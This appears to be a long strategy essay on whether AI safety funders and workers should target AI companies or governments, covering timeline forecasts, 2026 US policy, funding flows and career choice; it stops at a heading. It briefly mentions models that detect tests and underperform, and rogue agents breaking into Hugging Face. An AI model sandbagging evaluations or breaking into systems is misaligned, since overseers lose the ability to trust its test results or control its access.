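If AGI arrives before 2030, one of fewer than 15 companies already working on AI will probably build it, because newcomers won't have had time to develop the expertise. Campos thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the most likely to do so, and both had safety teams and leaders who had expressed concern about the risks. With so few companies to reach, every researcher there who starts to take the danger seriously is a large gain. Governments would be too slow, because politicians act only when voters care, and Campos expected a large enough change in public opinion to take more than seven years.

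After 2030 the advantage shifts to work on governments. More than 50 companies might be competing, some governments would have joined the race, and Chinese developers would be more likely to lead, so persuading today's leading companies would achieve less and ties to governments would be more useful. In the formula, a short timeline lowers *t*, the chance that a law comes in time, while a long one lowers *s*, the share of total risk that comes from the companies an advocate can reach.

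Campos gives "Focus on corporate governance" a 75% probability of being more promising under short timelines than under long ones. That figure doesn't compare corporate governance with government work, so someone could accept it and still think government work is better on every timeline, though by a smaller margin when time is short.

Campos also gave a 70% probability that national policy would have no "strong" positive effects if AGI came before 2030. A footnote sets a high bar for "strong", giving the example of rules that force companies to cut their best models off from outside networks during training. A law on testing and disclosure would not count, so national policy could still do moderate good under this forecast. In the comments on the post, however, Campos argued that rules need to be about this strong to reduce the risk of extinction at all.

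### Objections to the argument

Haydn Belfield thought Campos underrated governments, and compared AI with cyber weapons. States came to fund, regulate and direct much of the work on cyber weapons, and major states were behind the largest attacks, even though private contractors and criminals do much of the development. In the 1990s and 2000s, people had expected the private sector to stay in charge. Belfield expected states to take a similar role in AI, even if no government ran its own version of the Apollo programme.

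Campos replied that governments do ambitious things mainly on subjects the public isn't following, and that once the public cares, they do the least that will satisfy voters and the main interest groups. Campos also feared that state money would mostly speed AI up, but would have given national policy a significant share of resources if there were a better than even chance that, by 2030, some government would spend over $1 billion in a year helping a company develop AGI faster. The purpose would be to stop governments making very bad decisions, so even a believer in government involvement might have ended up doing defensive work.

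Another commenter objected to planning around a single date. Moving a median forecast by two years changes the chance of AGI arriving by any given year by only a few percentage points, so people who "have different timelines" often disagree less than they think. The commenter worried most about risky projects that look good only to someone far too confident that AGI is close. Campos agreed that funders should hedge, but thought that a single worker or organisation does better to pick a year and try to solve its part of the problem by then. That is sensible for one person, but if everyone picks the same year, the whole field is betting on a single date.

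Misha Yagudin doubted that the probabilities meant much. A recommendation such as building a safety community in China cannot be true or false, and the probability that a strategy is more promising in one world leaves out how much more promising it is. Someone who is 95% sure that company work is slightly better under short timelines has much less reason to change plans than someone who is 60% sure that it is ten times better.

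### The forecasts four years later

The forecasts in the table apply only if AGI arrives before 2030, so nobody can score them yet.

| Campos's forecast for a world with AGI before 2030 | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An organisation already trying to build AGI in 2022 will succeed first | 85% | On course: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic lead, and all three existed in 2022 |
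| A few suppliers will still control computing power | 60% | On course: Nvidia sells the chips used to train most frontier models |
| National policy will have no strong positive effects | 70% | On course: neither US nor EU law makes developers isolate models during training |

Campos's reasons have held up less well than the forecasts. Public opinion did not need seven years, since AI already mattered to many voters in the 2026 midterms. Governments also got involved early. A proposed federal licensing system would require developers to get approval before releasing a model, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This fits Belfield's picture, in which companies build and states direct, better than Campos's, in which governments arrive too late.

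But Campos was right that public attention can produce weak measures, such as California's SB 53. Campos was too hopeful about companies, though, if concerned managers typically respond to competition as Anthropic did when it retreated from its promise to pause.

One piece of Campos's advice no longer applies, because it depended on governments knowing little about AGI. Campos was 60% confident that avoiding publicity about AGI risk made more sense under short timelines, since a frightened government might join the race. Where governments already discuss AGI, Campos thought that talking about accidental risks was probably a good strategy.

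### Weighting a short future and a long one

Extending the earlier example to two worlds answers Yagudin's question about how much better one kind of work is, at least for invented figures. In the short world, the law has only a 20% chance of taking effect in time, so the government grant removes 0.008% of total risk, while the company grant removes 0.04%, as before. In the long world, the law's chance is 80%, so the government grant removes 0.032%. Other developers have overtaken some of today's leaders in that world, so the targeted developer accounts for 10% of the risk instead of 25%, and the company grant removes 0.016%.

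If *q* is the probability of the short world, company work has the higher expected value when

**0.04*q* + 0.016(1 − *q*) > 0.008*q* + 0.032(1 − *q*)**

This simplifies to 0.032*q* > 0.016(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/3.

| Probability of the short world | Company grant removes | Government grant removes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.021% | 0.027% |
| 33.3% | 0.024% | 0.024% |
| 50% | 0.028% | 0.020% |
| 70% | 0.033% | 0.015% |

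Someone who puts a 40% chance on short AI timelines should still choose company work, even though they think long timelines are more likely, because company work has a bigger advantage if timelines are short than government work has if they are long.

Real forecasts fall on both sides of one third. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that experts disagree too much for anyone to hold a narrow forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, well known for expecting AGI soon, gives a 28% chance that AI will match top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gives 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. Ord, who uses a somewhat different capability threshold, gives about a one in five chance within five years and a median of 2038.

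On Ord's figures, the government grant does better. On Kokotajlo's, the answer depends on how soon laws can take effect. If they can take effect by early 2029, the short world has a 28% probability and the government grant is slightly ahead. If they need until early 2033, that probability is 63% and the company grant is well ahead. An estimate of how long a law takes can therefore matter as much as a forecast of AI. Ord and Kokotajlo gave these figures earlier in 2026, and anyone who now expects a shorter timeline than they did then has more reason to favour companies.

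The calculation also assumes that catastrophe is equally likely in both worlds. The total risk cancelled out when both grants were compared in the same future, but here it does not. If catastrophe were twice as likely in the short world, removing a given percentage of the risk there would count twice as much, and company work would be the better choice whenever *q* was above one fifth.

### In which future does work achieve more?

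People who agree on how likely each AI timeline is can still disagree about which one to plan for. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the arguments, several of which favour planning for a short timeline. If the timeline is short, fewer people will have a chance to work on AI safety, so each person's work matters more. The near future is also easier to predict. If the overall risk is low, much of it probably lies in unusually fast scenarios. Finally, switching from short-term plans to long-term ones is easier than the reverse.

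The case for planning around longer timelines is that many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and that some projects, such as international agreements, need many steps in sequence. Delaney finds the case for short timelines a bit stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will have arrived. For Kokotajlo this would be around the start of 2029.

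Delaney disagrees with Campos about governments. Policy work inside developers can matter on very short timelines, but Delaney thinks US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines, while Chinese policy work needs longer ones. Delaney's view is plausible because governments can do some things without a new law. An adviser to an official who already has the power to act may get a result as quickly as an employee of a developer, so a low *t* for legislation is not an argument against all government-facing work.

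Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines "leverage" as the expected impact of work in a given scenario. It considers scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work against AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover, so preventing an AI takeover is worth less if a small group then seizes power.

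The research note gives two sets of estimates, under which a future without takeover is worth either 29% or 54% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027. A faster transition in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, while authoritarian states would be more likely to lead by 2045. Concentrating on 2027 therefore makes sense only if a worker can reduce takeover risk by roughly 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one, leaving aside how likely each date is. If the long world in the invented example were worth 50% more, company work would be the better choice only if the short world's probability were above 43%, up from 33%.

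These estimates are fragile. The two estimates of the chance that the people in power have good enough values in the 2027 scenario are 57% and 16%, and according to the note, repeating the exercise on a different day could change which scenario came out ahead. The note's practical distinction between people and money is more robust. People who already know the field can start at once, so they have the most leverage if timelines are short. It is hard to spend large sums effectively before 2027, because new organisations need time to hire and train staff, so funders may have more leverage closer to 2035. A researcher might therefore join an AI developer while a donor with the same beliefs about AI funds a slow political project.

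Forethought agrees with Campos that influence over developers will probably shrink with time. Many safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies. They would find it harder to reach the people in charge of a government project, and harder still if China took the lead.

### Preparing for a policy window

Delaney's case for long timelines included the political point that the Trump administration seemed unusually unlikely to listen. Political interest can change much faster than forecasts about AI. Whittlestone's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* contrasts Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, where US vice-president JD Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety.

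Whittlestone recommends three responses. Advocates can try to raise interest in safety. They can propose measures that also serve a goal the government already has, such as preparing for AI-assisted cyberattacks, provided they are honest about the benefit. Or they can write rules that have no chance of being adopted today and keep them ready for an incident or a change of government.

The last response relies on policy windows, which are short periods when lawmakers will consider a change they would normally ignore. Suppose $1 million of preparation adds 4 percentage points to a law's chance of passing if a window opens, and nothing otherwise. If a window has a 25% chance of opening in time, the preparation adds 1 point on average, the same as the government grant in the example. Funders would miss this benefit if they judged the preparation only by years when no window opened.

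Once a window has opened, the one-in-four chance becomes a certainty, so the government grant removes four times as much risk. It removes 0.032% in the short world and 0.128% in the long one. Company work would then be the better choice only if the short world had a probability above 93%. But a group that starts drafting on the day of an incident may finish after the window has closed, so usually only groups funded earlier can achieve the larger reduction. Preparation can also go out of date, because a bill written for the AI systems of 2024 may cover the wrong models by 2027.

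### Is a window open in December 2026?

In mid-September, days after Dario Amodei first called for a slowdown, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to respond. Two weeks later, Trump signed an accord with the heads of leading companies, including Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee to consider the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it says that turning these steps into law may make sense over time.

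Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October it told developers to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In early December six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

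The White House took only about three months to go from a promise to a hiring deadline, while two California bills had failed to deliver outside audits. But the audits in those bills would have been compulsory. The accord itself sets no penalty for a company that misses the White House deadline, although the Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken public promise as deceptive.

An agreement that every leading developer has signed could also weaken demand for a law, as the experiments on environmental programmes suggest. So far it has not deterred sponsors in Congress. By 4 December, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Unlike the bipartisan draft in June, none would override stronger state laws.

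The strongest proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let officials limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. These rules would meet Campos's definition of "strong". Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model, much as the Center for AI Policy proposed in its model bill of 2024. The resemblance shows that a proposal can come back after the organisation that first made it has closed, though it doesn't prove that Schiff's staff used the earlier text.

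The obstacle is getting the president's approval. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects members of the new Congress to want heavy regulation and Trump to prefer a light touch. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a bill with one Republican supporter would need many more to become law over Trump's objection. Londono, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and welcomes this constraint, thinks it could produce a modest law that addresses the main concerns.

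Only some measures therefore look politically feasible for now. Democrats will control both chambers from January and can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Trump's consent. A law making the accord's audits compulsory has a realistic chance, because Trump has already signed a text that contemplates such a law. Licensing and limits on capability growth probably need another serious incident, a change of mind by Trump or a new president. Trump's administration moved from Vance's speech in Paris to a safety accord in less than two years, so its position could change again in either direction.

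Even a law passed quickly might take effect too late. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. If Trump signed the bill in July 2027, the delayed parts would start in January 2029. Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance that AI will have matched top human experts by then. For anyone who expects AGI soon, a bill's starting dates deserve as much lobbying as its powers.

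Some preparation is useful whether or not Congress acts. The companies need auditors now, and nobody has much experience auditing a frontier developer. The MONITOR Act and the third bill, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, would both rely on independent organisations to check models. The SAFE AI Act would use government evaluators, but they would need similar methods. A group that wrote a good audit standard in January could improve what six companies do this winter and give legislators a tested text to copy.

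## How funders should divide their money

A funder who pays for an audit standard this winter will have less to spend on lobbying for the SAFE AI Act. To divide a budget well, a funder needs to know what other funders already support and how quickly good opportunities run out in each kind of work.

### Where the money and staff go now

The November 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates what thirteen funders give to AI safety. Together they expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, compared with roughly $570 million in 2025. Both totals are rough, because some funders give through one another and Coefficient Giving's 2026 figure also covers other catastrophic risks. The table lists the six largest funders.

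| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coefficient Giving** | $409 million | $1 billion | Technical research, training and governance |
| **OpenAI Foundation** | $0 | $250 million | Resilience to biological and cyber threats, model safety, young people |
| **Longview Philanthropy** | $60 million | $200 million | Company policies and regulation, among others |
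| **Macroscopic** | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
| **Astralis Foundation** | Unknown | $100 million | Safety and governance capacity in Europe and Asia |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | $35 million | $64 million | Restrictions on AI, constructive uses of AI |

None of these figures separates work on companies from work on governments. Coefficient Giving's public database comes closest because it describes individual grants. It lists 189 grants from its main AI fund in 2025, totalling $324.3 million, and 75 in 2026 up to the start of November, totalling $240.6 million. The average grant nearly doubled, from $1.7 million to $3.2 million.

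But the database is incomplete. It omits a $160 million grant from July 2026. Coefficient Giving also says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people), which is more than the database shows for the whole fund. So nobody can calculate the governance budget by subtracting that amount from the database's total.

The Forum post *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* counted three policy grants by searching Coefficient Giving's grants database only for the word "policy", and a commenter's correction raised the count to at least eight. One of the original three gave the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, $11.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. Coefficient Giving also ran an open call for governance projects until January 2026,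 and its closing notice, reproduced by Granted AI, said it expected its governance spending to keep growing. The corrected count still includes no large grant to a lobbying group. The only one the post identifies, which falls outside that count, is $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2024.

The best figures on staff come from Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy. In 2025 Green-Lowe used organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles to count people working on AI governance in the United States. Green-Lowe classed fellows and policy analysts as researchers, classed government-relations and communications staff as advocates, and divided managers and support staff between the two groups. The totals were 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

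Green-Lowe classified many people by quick judgement and kept the list private, so outsiders cannot check it. Green-Lowe also led an advocacy group that most large funders had turned down, and left its ten staff out of the count. Adding all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to 3.1 to one. Some researchers also spend time briefing officials, and Green-Lowe estimated that allowing for this would bring the original ratio just below three to one. The count is more than a year old, and safety groups have since hired for an election campaign.

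Even a perfect count of this kind would compare research with advocacy, not work on companies with work on governments. Someone who designs a safety framework for a developer and someone who studies licensing laws both count as researchers, so the ratio would be the same whether most researchers wrote for companies or for legislators.

Green-Lowe argues that advocates should outnumber researchers, just as builders outnumber surveyors on a building site. A surveyor is worth hiring for 1,000 builders, but if there are only two, the surveyor would do more good by helping them build. This is a fair point about research into laws that nobody is promoting. It applies less to research that companies can use directly, because a developer's staff can adopt a better test without a lobbyist. A single audit standard can also serve several developers and legislatures at once.

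### Why political work may be short of money

US tax law makes lobbying harder to fund. A 501(c)(3) charity that lobbies too much, or supports any candidate, can lose its status. Private foundations may give to 501(c)(4) groups only for non-partisan work and must follow a special procedure to monitor how the groups spend the money, so most don't give to them. Many corporate matching programmes and donor-advised funds (accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities) exclude 501(c)(4) groups.

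Individual donors have more freedom but lose the tax deduction. Since 2026, donors have received no deduction for the part of their yearly gifts that falls below 0.5% of their income. Above that, the federal deduction saves the highest earners at most 35 cents per dollar. For someone with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity, the first $25,000 earns no deduction, so the real cost is

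**$1,000,000 − 35% × ($1,000,000 − $25,000) = $658,750**

This donor could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4) at the same personal cost. The lobbying group would then have to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity. For smaller gifts, the difference can disappear. Someone with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 in a year gets no federal deduction, whether the money goes to a charity or a lobbying group. State taxes can increase the difference, and gifts of shares follow more complicated rules.

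An employer's donation match can matter more than the tax. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic matched gifts from its early employees at three to one. If a match like this applied only to charities, the donor's $1 million would become $4 million when given to a charity, and the lobbying group would have to do about six times as much good with each dollar as the charity.

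But tax law is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Michael Dickens points out that several 501(c)(3) groups that campaign publicly, such as PauseAI's US branch, are also short of money, although foundations could fund them without the extra procedure. Dickens thinks most large funders dislike this kind of advocacy.

Large funders have some reason to be wary of political grants. If Coefficient Giving paid for an attack on a legislator, opponents could use it to discredit hundreds of its other grantees. A failed campaign can also turn a party against AI safety as a whole, whereas a failed research project usually wastes only its own budget. Each large funder may therefore be right to choose political grants carefully, but their combined caution may leave political work underfunded. Small donors with few other grantees to protect can take more of these risks.

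### The closure of the Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. In two years, its staff had met congressional aides more than 400 times and persuaded three offices to accept changes to draft bills.

Green-Lowe and a former employee who wrote about the closure both partly blame funders. The former employee estimates that less than 3% of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, and that the major funders employ four academic researchers for every advocacy specialist. Funders with this mix of staff may find it easier to judge a research paper than a relationship with a committee aide. They also tend to ask for immediate results, while a group that prepares bills for a future crisis may have little to show until the crisis comes. Green-Lowe complained that major funders lacked written scoring rubrics, which might have exposed such biases.

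The former employee also reports the case against the group. People familiar with the funding decisions said its failings had mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. Some funders feared that a weak group would use up the little time aides had for AI, or make the subject partisan. Nobody consulted for the article thought the group had done more harm than good, but the author conceded that the group's impact was unknown.

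The closure is only weak evidence that funders reject lobbying in general, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported the group more than once and Coefficient Giving had funded Americans for Responsible Innovation. The funders may well have judged the group's management correctly, but they could still have been wrong to let its work end without a successor. A funder who values the work but doubts the leaders can pay to recruit new ones or help start another organisation. Any successor would have struggled to find better staff, though, because at the time more than ten fellowships trained AI safety researchers and none trained advocates.

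### Equal returns at the margin

Once a funder has judged how productive each kind of work is, they should compare the good done by the last dollar spent on each. If the last dollar spent on governments does more good than the last dollar spent on companies, moving a dollar from companies to governments increases the total good. The funder should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal good in both places, or until one side has no money left.

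The resulting split depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Let *x* be spending on companies and *y* spending on governments, and suppose that government work is twice as productive. If the good done grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good, the total is

**√*x* + 2√*y***

Another dollar adds 1/(2√*x*) if spent on companies and 1/√*y* if spent on governments. The best split makes these equal, so √*y* = 2√*x* and *y* = 4*x*. Governments therefore get 80% of the money and companies get 20%.

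Suppose government work is twice as productive as company work and returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending in one area adds the same amount of good. If funders spend *x* on companies and *y* on governments, the total good is ln *x* + 2 ln *y*, and another dollar adds 1/*x* on companies or 2/*y* on governments. These are equal when *y* = 2*x*, so governments should get two thirds of the money and companies one third. The faster returns diminish, the more evenly the money should be spread. If they hardly diminished at all, almost everything should go to governments. Two funders can therefore agree that government work is twice as productive and still want very different splits, for example because one of them thinks good lobbyists are scarce and so expects returns to diminish faster.

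Small errors in the split cost surprisingly little. This table uses the square-root version and a budget of any size.

| Share for governments | Good done, compared with the best split |
|---|---|
| 100% | 89% |
| 80% | 100% |
| 67% | 99% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 80% |
| 0% | 45% |

A funder who divides the money equally because the evidence is unclear loses only 5%, which is less than a funder who puts everything into the better option would lose. The difference between a good and a bad grant of the same kind is probably larger than 5%. Once a funder has a reasonable split, researching individual organisations will usually be more useful than arguing further about the percentages.

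Both formulas assume that the first dollars do the most good. This is wrong for work that needs a minimum size, such as a lobbying office that has to follow several committees at once. Half the money for such an office may achieve almost nothing, so a small funder should usually pay for one complete project rather than half of each of two projects.

### Filling the gaps that others leave

The rule about equal returns applies to all funders' combined spending. Suppose other funders already spend $85 million on governments and $5 million on companies, and a new funder with $10 million believes that government work is twice as productive. With square-root returns, the best division of the combined $100 million is then $80 million for governments and $20 million for companies, so the new funder should still give all $10 million to companies. If the others were spending $60 million on governments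 and $30 million on companies, the new funder should give all $10 million to governments.

Funders who disagree don't each need a balanced portfolio. Suppose two funders have $50 million each, and one wants 80% of all spending to go to work on governments while the other wants 80% to go to work on companies. If both divide their own money in those proportions, each kind of work gets $50 million. The totals are the same if each funder supports only the work it favours, and each then needs expertise in only one field.

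Dividing money well becomes harder when funders react to each other. If a donor gives $100,000 to an evaluator that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, Coefficient Giving can spend that money on its next-best grant, which is what the donor has in effect paid for. Small donors can avoid this by funding work that large funders can't or won't support, which is the best reason for individuals to favour 501(c)(4) groups.

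To find such work, donors need to know who has already funded what. *We're building grantmaking.ai* points out that an outsider cannot tell whether a project has all the money it needs or will close next quarter without $30,000. Databases help a little. *Announcing Trace* introduced one in August 2026 that covers $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. Manifund, the grants platform that runs Trace, warns that AI assigned most of the cause-area labels and may have made mistakes, and that some totals are guesses. A donor considering a particular group should still ask it what it would do with more money, and ask other funders whether they plan to give.

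Funders can also end up waiting for each other to pay. Some now use Lightcone Commons, a platform where they can share evaluators and split the cost of projects that several of them like. Matching offers are another solution. Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for a prize to start inspections between frontier developers, and will add up to $5 million more if other funders contribute. The inspections would resemble the visits that nuclear operators make to each other's plants. A funder who thinks company work lacks outside checks could increase Tallinn's contribution by adding to the prize.

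### What a hedge can do

Investors spread money across assets to avoid ruin. A funder who only wants to reduce total risk from AI as much as possible has less reason to do this, because a failed grant is no worse when other grants fail too. But if returns diminish, uncertainty can still favour a more even split. Suppose both kinds of work have square-root returns. If the funder is certain that government work is twice as productive as company work, the best split is 80% for governments and 20% for companies. If the funder is only 75% sure, and thinks company work is twice as productive otherwise, the expected productivities are 1.75 for governments and 1.25 for companies, and the best split is about 66–34.

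A funder who also wants to be confident of achieving something should choose grants that would fail for different reasons. Trump could veto a federal licensing law, but a veto would not stop a developer's testing team or officials in Brussels. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) offered about $10 million, in collaboration with Macroscopic, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. These grants partly hedge against failure in Washington.

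Funding work on both companies and governments does not always hedge against failure. Voluntary tests by companies and compulsory tests by governments would both be useless if models detected the tests and performed below their ability. To hedge against that, a funder would need to support something that doesn't rely on testing, such as better security for model weights or controls on chips.

### The money from AI companies' share listings

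The market valued Anthropic at a record $1.5 trillion when its shares began trading. Pollard values the co-founders' pledges at $112 billion at the listing price, and cites an estimate that leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a similar figure of about $40 billion, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*).

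Much of this money will probably go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. But if one twentieth of the $37 billion went to AI safety, the field's income would double from its 2026 level. Many of Anthropic's employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so organisations have a few months to prepare.

Some of the largest new funds cannot pay for lobbying. Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, into a public benefit fund. Olson reports that the company says it will not use the fund for lobbying or political giving in any country. If the fund pays for safety research, other donors should move some of their own money from research to political work, for the same reason as in the $10 million example. They should first check whether political work still needs the money, because employees of AI companies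 have also begun giving heavily to candidates.

Leicht doubts that political groups can use the employees' money well. In *The Flood*, written before the midterms, he argues that Washington has only a handful of established AI safety groups and that they mostly use the same tactics. Donors' views vary much more. Some want to nationalise the leading developers, while others think that releasing models to the public early is the only way to make them safe. A Republican who wants narrow rules for frontier AI, or a donor who wants to support one, may find no suitable group.

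Leicht also thinks money does less good when it goes to a few similar groups, because opponents can easily identify them and raise funds against them. He would prefer many groups with different allies and policies, so that if one strategy fails, the others can continue. Each group would need experienced staff, a reputation in Washington and tested messages. These take time to develop, so he wants existing funders to find founders and start organisations before the new money arrives. Future donors can help by saying now what they would fund.

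The opposing view is that a small movement should put all its money behind one strategy. On this view, Democrats will lead any regulation of technology and need the support of trade unions and child-safety groups, so safety donors should work with that alliance. Leicht replies that money is most useful at first, when it helps politicians find a position on AI that suits them, and that after that it mainly pays for expensive election fights.

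The fight over Bores supports Leicht's point about diminishing returns, but events in Congress give more support to the strategy he criticises. Safety groups rejected the June draft that would have overridden state laws, expecting a better offer later, and the three bills before Congress or in draft by early December have stronger safety rules and leave stricter state laws in place. But none has passed, and Trump could veto them all. If he does, the groups will need Republican allies, and Leicht's approach would be more likely to win them.

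### When one group can harm the others

Having more groups also makes it more likely that one of them will cause a scandal. If each group independently has a 5% chance of causing one in a given year, ten groups have a 40% chance of at least one. Leicht answers that if the groups really are separate, the public would blame only the group at fault. That is less likely if the same donor funds them all.

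Funders also differ in how much risk they see. If nine of ten funders decide a provocative campaign would do harm, the most optimistic one can still pay for it. Asking the others first would help, but giving every funder a veto would stop anything controversial.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had trouble reviewing grants that might do harm as well as good. It asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 such grants. The organisations had no vote, although earlier messages had wrongly suggested that they could block a grant. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had declined to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. A funder can avoid some of these problems by telling applicants at the start which conduct would disqualify them and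 who will decide.

The worry about partisanship may also be exaggerated. In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) argues that partisan support doesn't damage a cause that is already popular. The main example is Trump, who backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism because the policy was unpopular and the criticism was hurting him. If regulating AI companies is also popular, groups on both the left and right can make it harder for him to resist regulation.

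This is plausible for simple demands, such as making companies test their models. Voters know much less about thresholds for training compute or the powers of a licensing agency, so a politician may judge those details by which party proposed them. Hand-picked examples also can't show how often partisan support does damage. A funder could reasonably pay partisan groups to raise public concern and ask the people who draft bills to find sponsors from both parties.

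### When donors own part of the industry

A donor with shares in an AI company may lose money if the government regulates the company strictly. Suppose an employee owns $10 million in shares and has promised to give away 80% of them. A law that lowers the share price by 10% would cost this person $200,000 and reduce the gift by $800,000. Even someone who wanted no personal wealth would have a reason to dislike the law, because every cause they support would get less. A 10% fall would reduce the value of the Anthropic founders' pledges by $11 billion.

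Donors who work at AI companies might favour grants that promote voluntary rules, or laws that hurt a competitor more than their own employer. They might instead put safety first, as some of OpenAI's staff seem to have done when they gave to Bores.

Coefficient Giving said in October 2026 that it will by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, so that its policy work stays independent of them. It will donate the shares to a malaria charity (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). The older Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit is separate, and how much that nonprofit can give presumably still depends on Anthropic's success.

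Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. This policy is the clearest protection, but if every funder adopted it, AI safety groups would have to refuse most of the new wealth.

The problem is most serious for organisations that examine the companies. Stan points out that Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's rogue agents broke into Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and argues that independent scrutiny increasingly depends on the value of the companies being examined. If an evaluator's report lowers share prices, it could reduce the money available for the evaluator's next grant. A donor can limit this pressure by paying for several years in advance and giving up any say over what the evaluator publishes.

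A crash in the AI industry would threaten much of AI safety funding at once. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely frontier developers are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter guessed the chance was above 10%. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are also heavily invested in AI, so these older funders might have to cut their grants at the same time as the new ones.

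A crash in the value of Anthropic's shares might not matter if it came from a technical failure, since, as another commenter suggested, safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. But Chen also suggests that the government might shut down Anthropic in favour of another company's model. Anthropic's shareholders would then lose their money while AI remained as dangerous as before. Donors can prepare by selling some shares as soon as the rules allow and keeping enough for a few years' grants in safer assets. They would then also have less to lose from a strict law, and so less reason to oppose one.

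## How an individual should choose where to work

An employee who sells some shares in an AI company can also more easily afford to leave it for a government office or an advocacy group. Whether the move would do more good depends on which work matters more and on how well this person would do each job compared with the other people who could do it.

### Comparative advantage with two people

Suppose an engineer and a lawyer both want to reduce the risks of AI. The table shows how much good each would do in a year, in invented units.

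| | Company work | Government work |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | 10 | 8 |
| **Lawyer** | 3 | 6 |

The engineer and the lawyer produce 16 units between them if the engineer works on companies and the lawyer on governments, but only 11 the other way round. The engineer is better at both kinds of work, but gives up 1.25 units of company work for each unit of government work, while the lawyer gives up only half a unit. The lawyer therefore has a comparative advantage in government work.

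Now suppose that a unit of government work is worth *w* units of company work. The engineer should move to government work if 8*w* is more than 10, that is, if *w* is above 1.25. If *w* is 2, for example, the pair produce the equivalent of 28 units of company work with both in government work, and 22 if the engineer stays in company work. If *w* is below 0.5, the lawyer should move to company work instead. Between 0.5 and 1.25, each person should do the kind of work in which they produce more units. An engineer who produced only 2 units in government work should stay in company work until *w* reached 5.

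All this assumes that there is a job for anyone who wants one. If there is only one post of each kind, the engineer can take the government post only by sending the lawyer to the company. This is worth doing when

**8*w* + 3 > 10 + 6*w***

or when *w* is above 3.5. If the lawyer would leave the field rather than work on companies, the 3 disappears and the threshold rises to 5. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* draws the general lesson that comparative advantage matters when a community has a limited number of posts to fill and its members respond to each other's choices. Otherwise, people should simply do whatever has the most impact at the margin.

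*Comparative advantage in the talent market* recommends comparing oneself with the whole community, and calls comparing oneself with the wrong people a common error. For example, an engineer whose friends are all better engineers may conclude that policy is the right field, even though most of the other people available can't program at all.

### What the example leaves out

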